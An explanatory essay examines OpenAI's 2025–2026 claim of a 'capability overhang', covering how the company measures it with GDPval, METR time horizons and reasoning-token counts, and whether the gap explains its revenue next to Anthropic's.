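# OpenAI's claim that AI can do far more than people use it for

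## What OpenAI's leaders have said about unused AI ability

Capability overhang is OpenAI's term for the gap between what AI systems can do and what people, companies and countries do with them or gain from them. Since October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and several colleagues have described this gap as large and growing. AI companies say their models do much office work as well as professionals and mathematics better than almost anyone. Employers pay people enormous sums for such work, so one might expect AI companies to earn far more than they do. OpenAI's leaders say this is because the ability exists but mostly goes unused. If they are right, nobody can tell from an AI company's sales how good its models are. Another possibility is that the models are less able than advertised, or less useful.

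Annualized revenue, the usual figure for those sales, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. For example, a company that takes in $1 billion in a month has annualized revenue of $12 billion. Companies calculate it differently, and it is not a year's actual sales. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use, including the changes in habits and organization this requires. Reasoning tokens are the units of text a model generates while working towards an answer, and OpenAI counts them to measure how deeply a person uses AI.

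### The older meaning

Writers on AI research used the phrase "capability overhang" before OpenAI's executives did, with a slightly different meaning. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, Jack Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that the model had a capability overhang, as GPT-3 had before it. Clark, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded its rival Anthropic, meant that nobody, including OpenAI and its partners, yet knew the limits of what GPT-4 could do or what harm people might do with it. He expected users to discover the cleverest applications together over the following months and years.

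Clark uses "overhang" to mean abilities that no one has yet drawn out of a model. OpenAI uses it to mean abilities that some people already use but most do not. OpenAI's kind is easier to find evidence for, because a company can at least compare its most advanced users with everyone else, while nobody can measure an ability that hasn't been discovered.

### Autumn 2025: a gap in use

Altman mentioned the overhang almost in passing in October 2025, in a16z's interview *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, with Ben Horowitz and Erik Torenberg, two partners at the venture capital firm. Torenberg asked what had changed Altman's view of the world since ChatGPT came out. Altman spoke mostly about research, where breakthroughs had kept coming when he thought OpenAI had used up its luck. He cited the overhang, now "so immense", as a sign of how far the models had advanced. He said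 that most of the world thinks of AI as whatever ChatGPT does, that some people in Silicon Valley who use Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, think everyone else has no idea what is going on, and that a few scientists think the same of the Codex users.

Altman's sketch is good, but it doesn't include a number. When Horowitz suggested that OpenAI would not be building data centres on such a scale if it would never have a better model than today's, Altman agreed at once. He said the company would still expand, because it could not meet existing demand, but far less aggressively. In October, his case for the spending therefore rested mainly on future models, and unused ability was a smaller part of it than it would be later.

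On November 6, OpenAI put the claim in writing for the general public and policymakers in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). The post opens by observing that computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, holding a conversation like a person's, and daily life went on much as before. OpenAI wrote that most people still think of AI as chatbots and better search, while some systems beat the best humans at very hard intellectual competitions. It called the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense". It added that such systems seem more like "80% of the way to an AI researcher" than 20%, though they are still "spikey", meaning very strong at some things and weak at others.

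The November post's practical conclusions are about regulation: AI at about the current level should spread everywhere, and governments should add very little to the rules developers already face. The post does not mention revenue or use the word "overhang." Anyone who cites it as OpenAI's explanation of its sales is attributing a later argument to it.

The 80% figure is a judgment, and OpenAI gave no scale for checking it. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the admission about weaknesses. If a system wins competitions but fails at some ordinary step of a job, people may leave it unused because of that step. That would be a sound reason, and OpenAI doesn't say in the post how much of the immense gap has this cause.

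Six weeks later Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, published on December 18 as *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (2025). He said people at OpenAI used to sort possible futures by how soon very powerful AI would arrive and how quickly it would take off from there. He now wanted to add the size of the overhang as another dimension. He conceded that he had not thought hard about it before and must have assumed that, once models had a lot of value to offer, the world would soon work out how to use them. In his view, some programmers had done so, but most people were still asking GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, much the same questions they had asked GPT-4.

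Altman's admission of surprise carries some weight because it meant his forecast had been wrong. He had expected that the models would be very valuable and that people would quickly adopt valuable things. Slow uptake means that at least one of these expectations was mistaken, but it isn't enough to tell which. Altman concluded that he had been wrong about how quickly people adopt valuable things, and he still held that the models were very valuable.

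In that conversation, he also now defined the overhang in economic terms, as the gap between the value GPT-5.2 could produce and the value the world had gotten from it. This led to the frozen-model argument, that revenue could grow a great deal even if models stopped improving.

### January 2026: a gap in value

Fidji Simo, who is in charge of OpenAI's products, wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that models can do far more than most people experience day to day. She made this gap the company's theme for the year in the plan, which she shared first with staff and then with the public. She wrote that the leader in AI will be whichever company turns research into undeniably useful products. She planned a ChatGPT that remembers consumers' goals and acts on them without being asked, and a Codex that behaves like a colleague for developers. For businesses,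 she promised to "reduce capability overhang" and so generate broader economic value.

Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, had made a similar claim shortly before. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* summed up both claims as "users are the bottleneck, not models". This summary is a little unfair to Simo, whose plan gives OpenAI most of the work. If people need a better product to use AI's abilities, the current product is at least partly at fault. Nadella's agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Microsoft sells AI software and has a large stake in OpenAI.

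The official definition followed on January 18, 2026, in OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment*. OpenAI now defined the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, firms and countries get from them at scale, and it urged the whole world to track this gap. The evidence in the post, however, is about use. OpenAI reported that the typical power user uses seven times as much "thinking power", and therefore seven times as much computing power, as the typical user. It concluded that power users can produce more economically valuable work.

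The gap in how much people use AI can close without closing the gap in how much they gain from it, and the reverse is also true. An accountant might set a model to work for hours on a tax problem, find a mistake in the answer and redo the job by hand, gaining nothing from a lot of AI use. Someone else might type a single sentence about a blood test, go to the right doctor and gain more than most power users do in a year. OpenAI can count tokens on its own servers, but to know what customers gain, it would have to look at what happened afterwards in their firms and their lives. The figure of seven times the thinking power measures a gap in use, but the post treats it as if it measured a gap in value.

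OpenAI's revenue is also different from the value its customers get from AI. A company might save millions with a cheap subscription, and OpenAI would receive very little of that. Competition between AI companies tends to reduce OpenAI's share by lowering prices. So even if people learned to get full value from AI, they might not pay OpenAI much for it.

Days later, on January 21, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, used the term in yet another sense. In OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), he described an overhang "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else". This is a gap between users, or between countries, so it would disappear if everyone used AI equally badly. Osborne warned that a few countries could pull ahead in ways that others would find hard to reverse, and he pointed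 to a usage report that OpenAI released the same day.

After the World Economic Forum in Davos, the yearly meeting of executives and politicians, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote on LinkedIn that the overhang had kept coming up there. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, reported for Fortune that Friar described a mismatch between powerful tools and the shallow way most organizations use them, and that she repeated the sevenfold figure. Other finance chiefs had told Friar that deployment depends on returns, clean data and simpler systems, which she called "a change-management challenge, not a belief gap". But a finance chief who waits for returns before buying is not yet convinced that the tool will pay for itself in their company, so these remarks support OpenAI's claim less than they seem to.

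### Altman's talks and the rest of 2026

Altman kept returning to the subject in early 2026, and his claims grew stronger. At a town hall with people who build AI products, he called the overhang "huge and growing", according to Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter*, and described it as the gap between what models can do and what most people can figure out how to get out of them. On February 5 he told the hosts of the technology talk show TBPN that better tools would matter more than more intelligence for a little while, because so much intelligence was already unused, according to Stellar Moments' summary of the interview, *Sam Altman on GPT-5.3 Codex, the Capability Overhang* (2026).

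At a summit held by the network equipment maker Cisco in the same weeks, Altman said that a few months earlier he might have called the gap bigger than at any time except the launch of ChatGPT, and that it now felt bigger even than that. Asked whether the world was absorbing AI more slowly than he had expected, he said yes, and that he had simply been naive. Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman on the Biggest Capability Overhang in AI History* (2026) quotes both remarks. Altman was describing an impression, and he cited no series of measurements showing that the gap is widening. Saying that it is growing is a much stronger claim than saying that it is large. It is plausible that models improved faster than habits changed in 2025 and 2026, which would widen the gap, but confirming this would require measurements.

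In August, Sam Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language account, *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). The following month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman doubted whether people who use ChatGPT in place of a search engine benefit at all from a smarter model. He thought that getting a billion users to try new kinds of task would take "change management", but that the AI could help by telling people what else it can do for them.

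The most concrete example came on October 29 in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). The host, John Collison of the payments company Stripe, asked why it had taken so long to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, when models had been good at finding such flaws for some time. Altman said that the models had kept getting better, and that people "just hadn't really used them" to look through everything out there. Only the second reason is about unused ability. Even though it's easy to recognize success in finding flaws, it's hard to tell how much each reason mattered, because nobody ran the older models over all that code to see what they would have missed.

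Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about working with AI, supported the claim from outside OpenAI, arguing in September that people barely use the abilities of existing models. *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) defines "overhang" as the gap between what models can do and "what almost anyone is doing with them", so the January definition had not replaced the earlier one. His examples include a film trailer that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model at the time, made by operating the 3D modelling program Blender. Mollick discovered by accident that it could do this, which makes it an overhang in Clark's old sense. But Mollick is an expert who chose the task, could spot the mistakes, and had a forthcoming book on the subject to promote.

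### What the claim asks for, and whether it is advertising

When OpenAI's leaders talk about unused AI ability, they ask different things of different audiences. They ask customers to use AI more, and more deeply. At the Cisco summit, Altman warned that companies that cannot quickly adopt AI co-workers will be at a huge disadvantage.

OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang*, its usage report of January 2026, offers governments partnerships to close the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. The partnerships cover education, health, skills training, cybersecurity, disaster relief and support for start-ups. Osborne was pitching the programme to officials in Davos that week, and RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life* reported that the company also wanted governments to build more data centres.

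OpenAI's argument implies that investors should wait, though no OpenAI statement puts it so bluntly. If AI is already capable and people's habits are lagging, sales that look small relative to the technology are a sign of room to grow. Friar (2026) gave the friendliest version of this argument on September 8 in *The Work Now Within Reach*, without using the word "overhang". She wrote that OpenAI earns more as use deepens, and reported that people on individual plans send roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and have tried about twice as many kinds of task. She did not explain whether the average includes people who had stopped using the product by then.

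All three requests would bring OpenAI money. The German technology site heise wrote of the January report that the warning was "of course, also advertising". heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* partly criticizes OpenAI's motive, arguing that more use benefits OpenAI first and that a company governments depend on becomes too big to fail. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the TBPN interview, Altman presented OpenAI's own advertising as a way to reduce the overhang by teaching people what they could do with the models.

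OpenAI benefits if people use AI more, but that does not settle whether its claim is true. A drug company that complains that doctors prescribe its drug too rarely also has an obvious interest, and it may be right; the way to check is to look at the trials. OpenAI's claim should likewise be judged on the evidence, but the usage data belong to the company, so outsiders cannot repeat the count.

The critics' other points are harder to dismiss because they explain the same facts differently. heise's writer suspected that AI may not yet be ready for use everywhere, which would mean that some of the supposed ability is missing. The technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote in *How will OpenAI compete?* that talk of a "capability gap" looked like a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that its market plainly wants. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay,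 and 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Evans doubted that a better model would help someone who cannot think of anything to ask it this week, and suggested that a chatbot may be the wrong product for many purposes, however good the model.

Even if the chatbot is the wrong product, as Evans argues, the model may still have all the unused ability Altman attributes to it, and Simo's plan for 2026 rests on nearly the same diagnosis. Evans disagrees with OpenAI about who will profit. Another company may build the product that uses that ability, on a rival's model, and the overhang could then close without raising OpenAI's sales.

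## How OpenAI measures the gap

To measure the capability overhang, OpenAI needs one figure for what models can do and another for what people do with them. It points to GDPval, its own test of office work, and to outside research on the length of tasks models can finish as measures of ability. It measures use by counting reasoning tokens in ChatGPT.

### GDPval

GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including editors, compliance officers and social workers, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew the tasks from their own work, and each task ends in something a client or boss could use, such as a slide deck or a legal analysis. A model and a professional each do the task. Another expert then compares the two results without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. OpenAI's usual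 score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, scored 38.8%. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 70.9% that December, and GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% by April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). In less than a year, experts went from usually preferring the professional's work to rarely preferring it, which is strong evidence that the models' ability on such tasks grew fast.

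Counting ties along with wins makes the score a little generous. If a model and a professional are equally good and the experts call a tie in 20% of comparisons, the model wins 40% and scores 60%. Ties came up when Altman discussed GDPval with Kantrowitz in December 2025, but he then described a co-worker who hands back something you like better 70% or 74% of the time (74% was for GPT-5.2 Pro). Both percentages include ties.

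In the same conversation, Altman volunteered a more important caveat. He said the tasks are "small, well-scoped" and leave out much of what people do in teams, as well as open-ended creative work such as figuring out a new product. In GDPval, someone has already decided what needs doing and written the brief, which is a good part of the work in many jobs.

OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks, so outsiders can examine a sample. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) compares the output of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Code and open-source alternatives on some of them.

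The results tables for OpenAI's next two big launches didn't include a new wins-or-ties share. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave results from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It rates models by Elo, the chess system in which a player's rating depends on whom they beat. GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model of that release, had about 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 about 1,494. By the usual chess formula, that 254-point gap means Sol's work would beat GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. That's a big improvement, but it can't be converted into a new figure for how often a model matches a professional.

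OpenAI's September tables for GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score, but they listed a score of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests long professional workflows in 55 fields. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 5.2 points higher, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam. The scores are not directly comparable, because only GDPval measures the model against a professional. But the difference fits Altman's caveat that the tasks in GDPval are the tidier part of office work.

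### An hour or thirty minutes

OpenAI's other evidence on ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. They define a task's length as the time a person needs, regardless of how long the model takes. The model succeeds less often on longer tasks. The researchers fit a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

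In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that AI could do tasks that take a person more than an hour. *Ending the capability overhang*, its January 2026 report, states that frontier models could "reliably complete" tasks that take experts more than 30 minutes, up from about one minute in 2022. The January figure is probably lower because "reliably" implies a higher success rate. An hour is consistent with models succeeding 50% of the time, and half an hour with 80%. This is an inference, because OpenAI gave no success rate for the January figure. The footnote for that figure cites METR's March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which predates GPT-5 and so can't be the source of a figure for January 2026 models.

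The January numbers are at least consistent with each other. OpenAI wrote that task length doubles roughly every seven months. The 37 months from the end of 2022 to January 2026 contain a little over five doublings, which would increase one minute to about 39 minutes.

The size of the gap depends on the chosen success rate. A model that fails half the time is useful to someone who asks for ten versions of a small program and keeps the one that runs, but not to a payroll clerk. If OpenAI counts hour-long tasks as something AI can do, part of the gap it finds is work that AI fails at half the time, and many people have good reason not to use AI for that work.

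### Counting tokens

*Ending the capability overhang* is OpenAI's main attempt to measure use. OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens that ChatGPT generated for each person active in a month, and called the result "thinking capabilities". The idea is that models reason longer on harder questions, so people who ask harder questions use more tokens. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI looked only at ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month and all have access to the reasoning models. It defined the typical user as the median subscriber and the power user as the subscriber at the 95th percentile.

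The sevenfold gap that OpenAI's leaders cite is between these two subscribers. The power user consumes almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message as the typical user. Much of the gap therefore comes from the power user sending more messages, perhaps two and a half times as many if the same people lead both rankings.

OpenAI's staff use 15 times as many tokens as the typical subscriber and more than five times as many per message, even without counting Codex, which its engineers use heavily. OpenAI cited this as a sign that the real overhang is larger than sevenfold. But it compared the average employee with the median subscriber, and a few heavy users can pull an average far above the median. If five subscribers use 1, 1, 1, 2 and 20 units, for example, their average is 5 but their median is 1. OpenAI did not publish the average for Plus subscribers, which would have allowed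 a fairer comparison. Its employees also build AI for a living, so it is hard to know how much of their use would make sense for someone in another job, such as a dentist.

OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that the leading ones use three times as many reasoning tokens per person as the lagging ones, counting only active Plus subscribers. The highest averages were in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI sensibly suggests that where the $20 subscription is a larger share of income, the people who pay for it may be unusually intensive users. But this selection bias makes the ranking a poor guide for the governments the report addresses. If Pakistan made subscriptions cheaper, more casual users would sign up, and its average would probably fall.

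The other comparisons between countries are more informative, because they show what people do. Users in Singapore, the leading country for coding, send more than three times as many coding messages as those in a typical country. For looking up information and making images or other media, the leading countries are only 46% ahead of a typical country.

### Offices and the six-month study

For companies, OpenAI has usage data and a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 firms. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that among people who use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, at least once a month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. OpenAI repeated these figures in the January report as evidence of the overhang, but left out the matching figures for daily users, which are 3%, 1% and 1%. Nearly all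 daily users have therefore tried all three tools. The survey measures more than whether workers have tried a tool once, which is a low bar.

Three quarters of the workers surveyed said AI had improved the speed or quality of their work. Enterprise users said it saved them an average of 40 to 60 minutes per day of use. Those who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits, OpenAI's unit of paid use, as those who reported saving nothing. People who used ChatGPT for about seven kinds of task reported saving five times as much time as those who used it for about four. OpenAI concluded that the benefits "scale directly with depth of use".

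This is OpenAI's best evidence linking use to value, but it is weak. Workers estimated their own time savings, and people are not good at guessing how long a task would have taken without AI. The link is also only a correlation. Programmers and market analysts may use AI more and save more time because their work suits it, while a warehouse manager who used it the same way might save very little. Workers who reported no savings also used credits, so some use produced no benefit that the user could see.

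In the newest figures on use, which Friar gave in September 2026, users send about 50% more messages a day six months after signup and try about twice as many kinds of task. If the same people do learn to use AI more over time, that supports OpenAI's view that habits are lagging behind the technology.

The study may have left out people who quit, which alone could account for the rise in messages. For example, half of 100 new users might send two messages a day and the other half six, for an average of four. If all the light users leave within six months and nobody else changes their habits, the average among those who remain is six, which is 50% higher. If the study counts the people who left as sending zero, the average is three, or 25% lower than at the start. The number of tasks people have tried is a running total, so it can never fall, even for someone who tried ten things and went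 back to one. OpenAI could settle both points by publishing what share of each month's new users were still active six months later, and how many kinds of task they did in that month.

### Uneven use and idle ability

The sevenfold ratio shows that use of ChatGPT is uneven, but nearly every product has some people who use it far more than the rest. The keenest readers at a public library may borrow seven times as many books as a typical member, which doesn't mean the typical member should read more. To show that the model's abilities are going unused, OpenAI would also need to know that typical users have work the model could do well but don't use it for.

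The ratio can also stay the same when the overhang changes. If every subscriber doubled their use, the overhang would shrink, but the ratio would still be seven. It would also stay at seven if OpenAI released a far better model and nobody changed their habits, even though the overhang would grow. OpenAI described the overhang as "widening" in January, but it published the ratio for only one period, and even a series of such ratios wouldn't show whether the overhang is widening.

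Tokens are also a questionable unit. Models do better on GDPval when they reason for longer, which uses more tokens, but better models often need fewer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens". Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, against 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By OpenAI's measure, a customer who switches to a more efficient model and gets better work from fewer tokens is using AI less deeply. This matters less for the January comparison, which covers people on the same plan over the same period, than it would for tracking the overhang over several years.

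Token counts can also grow far faster than any plausible benefit. The average organization using OpenAI's models through its programming interface consumed about 320 times as many reasoning tokens in late 2025 as a year earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its internal use of tokens by AI agents had grown about 22-fold in six months, but added that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own". Its customers' token counts should be read with the same caution.

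In a footnote to the January report, OpenAI called the comparison of power users with typical users "an imperfect proxy" because, unlike GDPval and a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath, it does not capture the ceiling of what the tools can do. OpenAI argued that the proxy probably understates the overhang, since it leaves out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan and abilities available only to developers. It also promised better measurements.

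The reply is partly fair. Even power users probably miss a lot of what the models can do, and the comparison leaves out people who don't pay for ChatGPT, who are most of its users. But the reply depends on heavier use being better use. If some of the power users' tokens go to long answers that nobody reads, or to repeated attempts at something the model can't do, the sevenfold figure overstates how much ability others are leaving unused. OpenAI's data can't show which error is larger.

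GDPval and the usage report also can't be combined into a single measure of the gap, because GDPval gives a percentage of tasks and the usage report gives a ratio of tokens.

A direct measure would use the same unit for what AI can do and what people use it for, most obviously tasks that people do at work. Researchers could take a random sample of the tasks a firm's employees did last month, including the briefs and missing files, and record where they used AI. They could then have a model attempt the rest and ask the employer which results were worth the cost of the model and of having someone check its work. If AI would have been worthwhile on 40% of the tasks and employees used it on 10%, the overhang would be 30 percentage points. Repeating the exercise each year would show whether the overhang is growing.

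A cheaper test would teach a random selection of typical users to work the way power users do, then compare how much they get done with how much the rest do. If they gain about as much as the power users report, typical users were leaving much of AI's ability unused. If they gain little, the power users' gains came mostly from having work better suited to AI. OpenAI has enough customers to run this trial, and it has already matched survey answers to usage records for its report on companies.

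## From unused ability to revenue: the argument and OpenAI's sales

OpenAI's usage data don't show how much the company would earn if people used AI more. The clearest case of an OpenAI leader tying the overhang to revenue is a guess Altman made in December 2025, when Kantrowitz asked him whether data centres built with debt would lose value if models stopped improving. Altman was confident that the models would get much better, but he said that even with the model frozen at GPT-5.2, OpenAI could create far more value and therefore more revenue: "I bet a huge amount."

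### The frozen-model argument

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. GPT-5.2 can produce far more economic value than the world has gotten from it.
2. Inertia is the main obstacle, and it wears off with time, even without a better model.
3. Customers who get more value from the model will pay OpenAI more.
4. So OpenAI's revenue could grow a great deal even if its models stopped improving.

The step about payment is the weakest in the argument, and Altman didn't defend it. The sevenfold gap in use is between subscribers who all pay $20 a month. If a typical subscriber began to work like a power user, OpenAI would have to supply seven times the thinking power but would still collect $20 a month, unless the subscriber moved to a more expensive plan. Revenue follows use more directly for developers and companies that pay by use, but they also pay for failed attempts, so their bills don't measure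 the value they get.

It also matters whose models stop improving. Kantrowitz had asked about progress stopping in general. In that case OpenAI's rivals would probably catch up with GPT-5.2, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the models. The world might gain enormously while OpenAI gained little. If only OpenAI's models stopped improving, many customers would leave for better ones. The argument is therefore stronger for the AI industry than for any one company in it. A general stop would at least save OpenAI a lot of money on training. Altman said the company would become profitable much earlier if it weren't increasing its training costs so fast.

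The argument has some support from outside OpenAI. In *An update on AI's most important number*, a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) judged that revenue would "almost certainly continue to grow for a while" if AI progress stopped. This is more modest than the huge amount of growth Altman described. They expect growth from the spread of AI to slow after a few years, unless each new level of ability starts its own wave of adoption.

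In their account, better models played a large role in past growth. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023. They suggest that the 2026 surge began when coding agents became good enough, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In both cases, months of rapid adoption followed a better product, so it is hard to say how much of the growth would have happened if the model had stopped improving.

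Altman told a16z in October 2025 that OpenAI would build less aggressively if it had only that day's model. That is compatible with the frozen-model argument. At the time of the December interview, OpenAI was approaching $20 billion in annualized revenue and had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure over many years. Its revenue could have grown several times over on a frozen model without justifying that spending.

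Altman also made a remark in October that fits the argument less well. Asked how best to judge models' abilities now that companies game the benchmarks, he named scientific discovery and then said revenue was "kind of an interesting one". If fast-growing revenue is evidence that a model is good, disappointing revenue must be at least weak evidence that it isn't.

### Short of users or short of computers?

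In the December interview, Altman also explained OpenAI's revenue quite differently, saying that a lack of computing power limited it. He thought that doubling the company's compute would double its revenue. He said OpenAI had always been able to sell its compute well and would again fail to meet demand in 2026.

A month later, Friar (2026) published figures to support this in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She measured computing power by how much electricity the data centres can draw, in gigawatts. The last column shows her revenue figures divided by her computing power figures.

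| Year | Annualized revenue | Compute | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 GW | $10 billion |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 GW | $10 billion |
| 2025 | over $20 billion | about 1.9 GW | about $10.5 billion |

The ratio is steady, and Friar wrote that more compute would have brought faster adoption and more revenue. But the ratio would also be steady if OpenAI bought compute to match the sales it expected, even with no shortage of compute. Friar wrote that the company commits capital in stages "against real demand signals", so expected sales partly determine how much compute it has. Better models could also have increased both compute and revenue. Three yearly figures can't separate these possibilities.

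The gigawatts also cover OpenAI's research computers. Altman told a16z that when chips are scarce, OpenAI almost always gives research priority over products. The shortage customers see is therefore partly OpenAI's choice, and if its compute doubled, much of the increase might go into training new models.

Anthropic's ratio has been much less steady. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about Anthropic's data centres, puts its compute at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 in 2026. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, estimates its annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Revenue per gigawatt therefore rose from roughly $6 billion to $16 billion. The comparison is crude, because the dates may not match and cloud partners may run some of the models on their own machines. Still, compute evidently does not turn into sales at a fixed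 rate of $10 billion per gigawatt.

Can a lack of demand and a lack of compute both limit revenue at the same time? If every server is busy, persuading people to use AI more brings in no extra revenue until new servers arrive, but new servers will stand idle if people can't think what to use AI for.

The best reconciliation is that the two shortages affect different people. A software company might want to buy twice as many tokens as OpenAI can sell it, while hundreds of millions of other people occasionally ask ChatGPT for a recipe. More compute would let OpenAI sell more to the software company now, while demand from the others would grow later, as they learned to use ChatGPT for more. The compute shortage may also cause some of the overhang, because a company with too few chips has reason to keep its best model from free users, who then don't find out what it can do.

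Timing may also help. "At times, capacity leads usage. At other times, usage leads capacity," Friar wrote. That is plausible, but it lets OpenAI attribute almost any disappointing quarter to a shortage of either capacity or usage. Altman said, however, that if OpenAI had a lot of compute it couldn't use profitably, it would be reasonable to ask how the plan was going to work.

### Value that stays with users

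OpenAI may also earn little because users keep most of the value. By September 2026 its products had more than a billion weekly users, according to Friar, and most people who use ChatGPT don't pay. Someone who uses the free version to sort out a dispute with a landlord has already benefited from the model's ability. Teaching that person to use AI better would not bring OpenAI any money, but a subscription or an advertisement might.

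Altman gave his best evidence of value in December 2025, when Kantrowitz brought up businesses that reported no return on AI. He answered that other businesses say they would still pay for GPT-5.2 if it cost ten times as much. If they mean it, those businesses already get a great deal of value from the model, and OpenAI is selling it to them cheaply. Their remarks aren't evidence of an overhang, because they are about ability the businesses already use.

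Anthropic said that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, a report on its filing for a stock market listing. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. It might have risen by $6 billion without the reductions, although the lower prices may have attracted some of the extra use. The $600 million covers only one quarter's reductions and leaves out anything customers would have been willing to pay above the old prices.

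### What the revenue figures measure

Annualized revenue can be far above a fast-growing company's actual sales. Anthropic's was over $9 billion at the end of 2025, but it took in only about $4.6 billion that year. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI expected about $35 billion of actual revenue in 2026 and about $70 billion of annualized revenue by the end of that year. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, compared the focus on annualized revenue to studying a kindergartner's report card. The figures for both companies come from Bloomberg's reporting, which 董静 summarized in Chinese in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*.

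Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to an unnamed person cited by Reuters Breakingviews and quoted in Willison (2026). A busy month of coding therefore counts 13 times, though the customers haven't promised to repeat it. OpenAI reportedly uses a similar method, adding a projection of recent use to income from active subscriptions, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune.

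OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through partners differently, which caused a $20 billion discrepancy in reports of OpenAI's revenue. On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annualized revenue had almost reached $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July. Nine days later, the reported figure was $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that if a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the whole $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

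The lower figure of $50 billion fits the other reports and does not mean that OpenAI lost $20 billion of business. If revenue on OpenAI's own method also grew by about 70% over the quarter, it rose from about $29 billion annualized to $50 billion. The average is close to $40 billion a year, or about $10 billion for three months. That matches the third-quarter revenue OpenAI gave investors, according to one person familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

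### The stall

OpenAI's sales stopped growing in the autumn, according to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal in December. Annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan. The newspaper at least partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, according to Forlini (2026) in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. One early tester "genuinely hated" aspects of the model and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was impressed by how well OpenAI's tools operate a computer.

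The plan must have been for about $62 billion, a little over three times the level at the end of 2025. OpenAI reached two and a half times that level, which would be a very good year for most companies. If annualized revenue stays at $50 billion through December, the fourth quarter will bring in about $12.5 billion, 25% more than the third quarter, and the stall would not show up in quarterly revenue until early 2027.

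Anthropic's figures are firmer, because the quarterly ones come from its filing.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue, 2026 | about $7 billion (implied by the growth rate) | $11.6 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue, 2026 | about $10 billion (unnamed source) | $17.0 billion |
| Growth between the quarters | nearly 50% (unnamed source) | about 47% |
| Latest annualized revenue | about $50 billion, end of November (unnamed sources) | about $80 billion, end of October (Sacra's estimate) |

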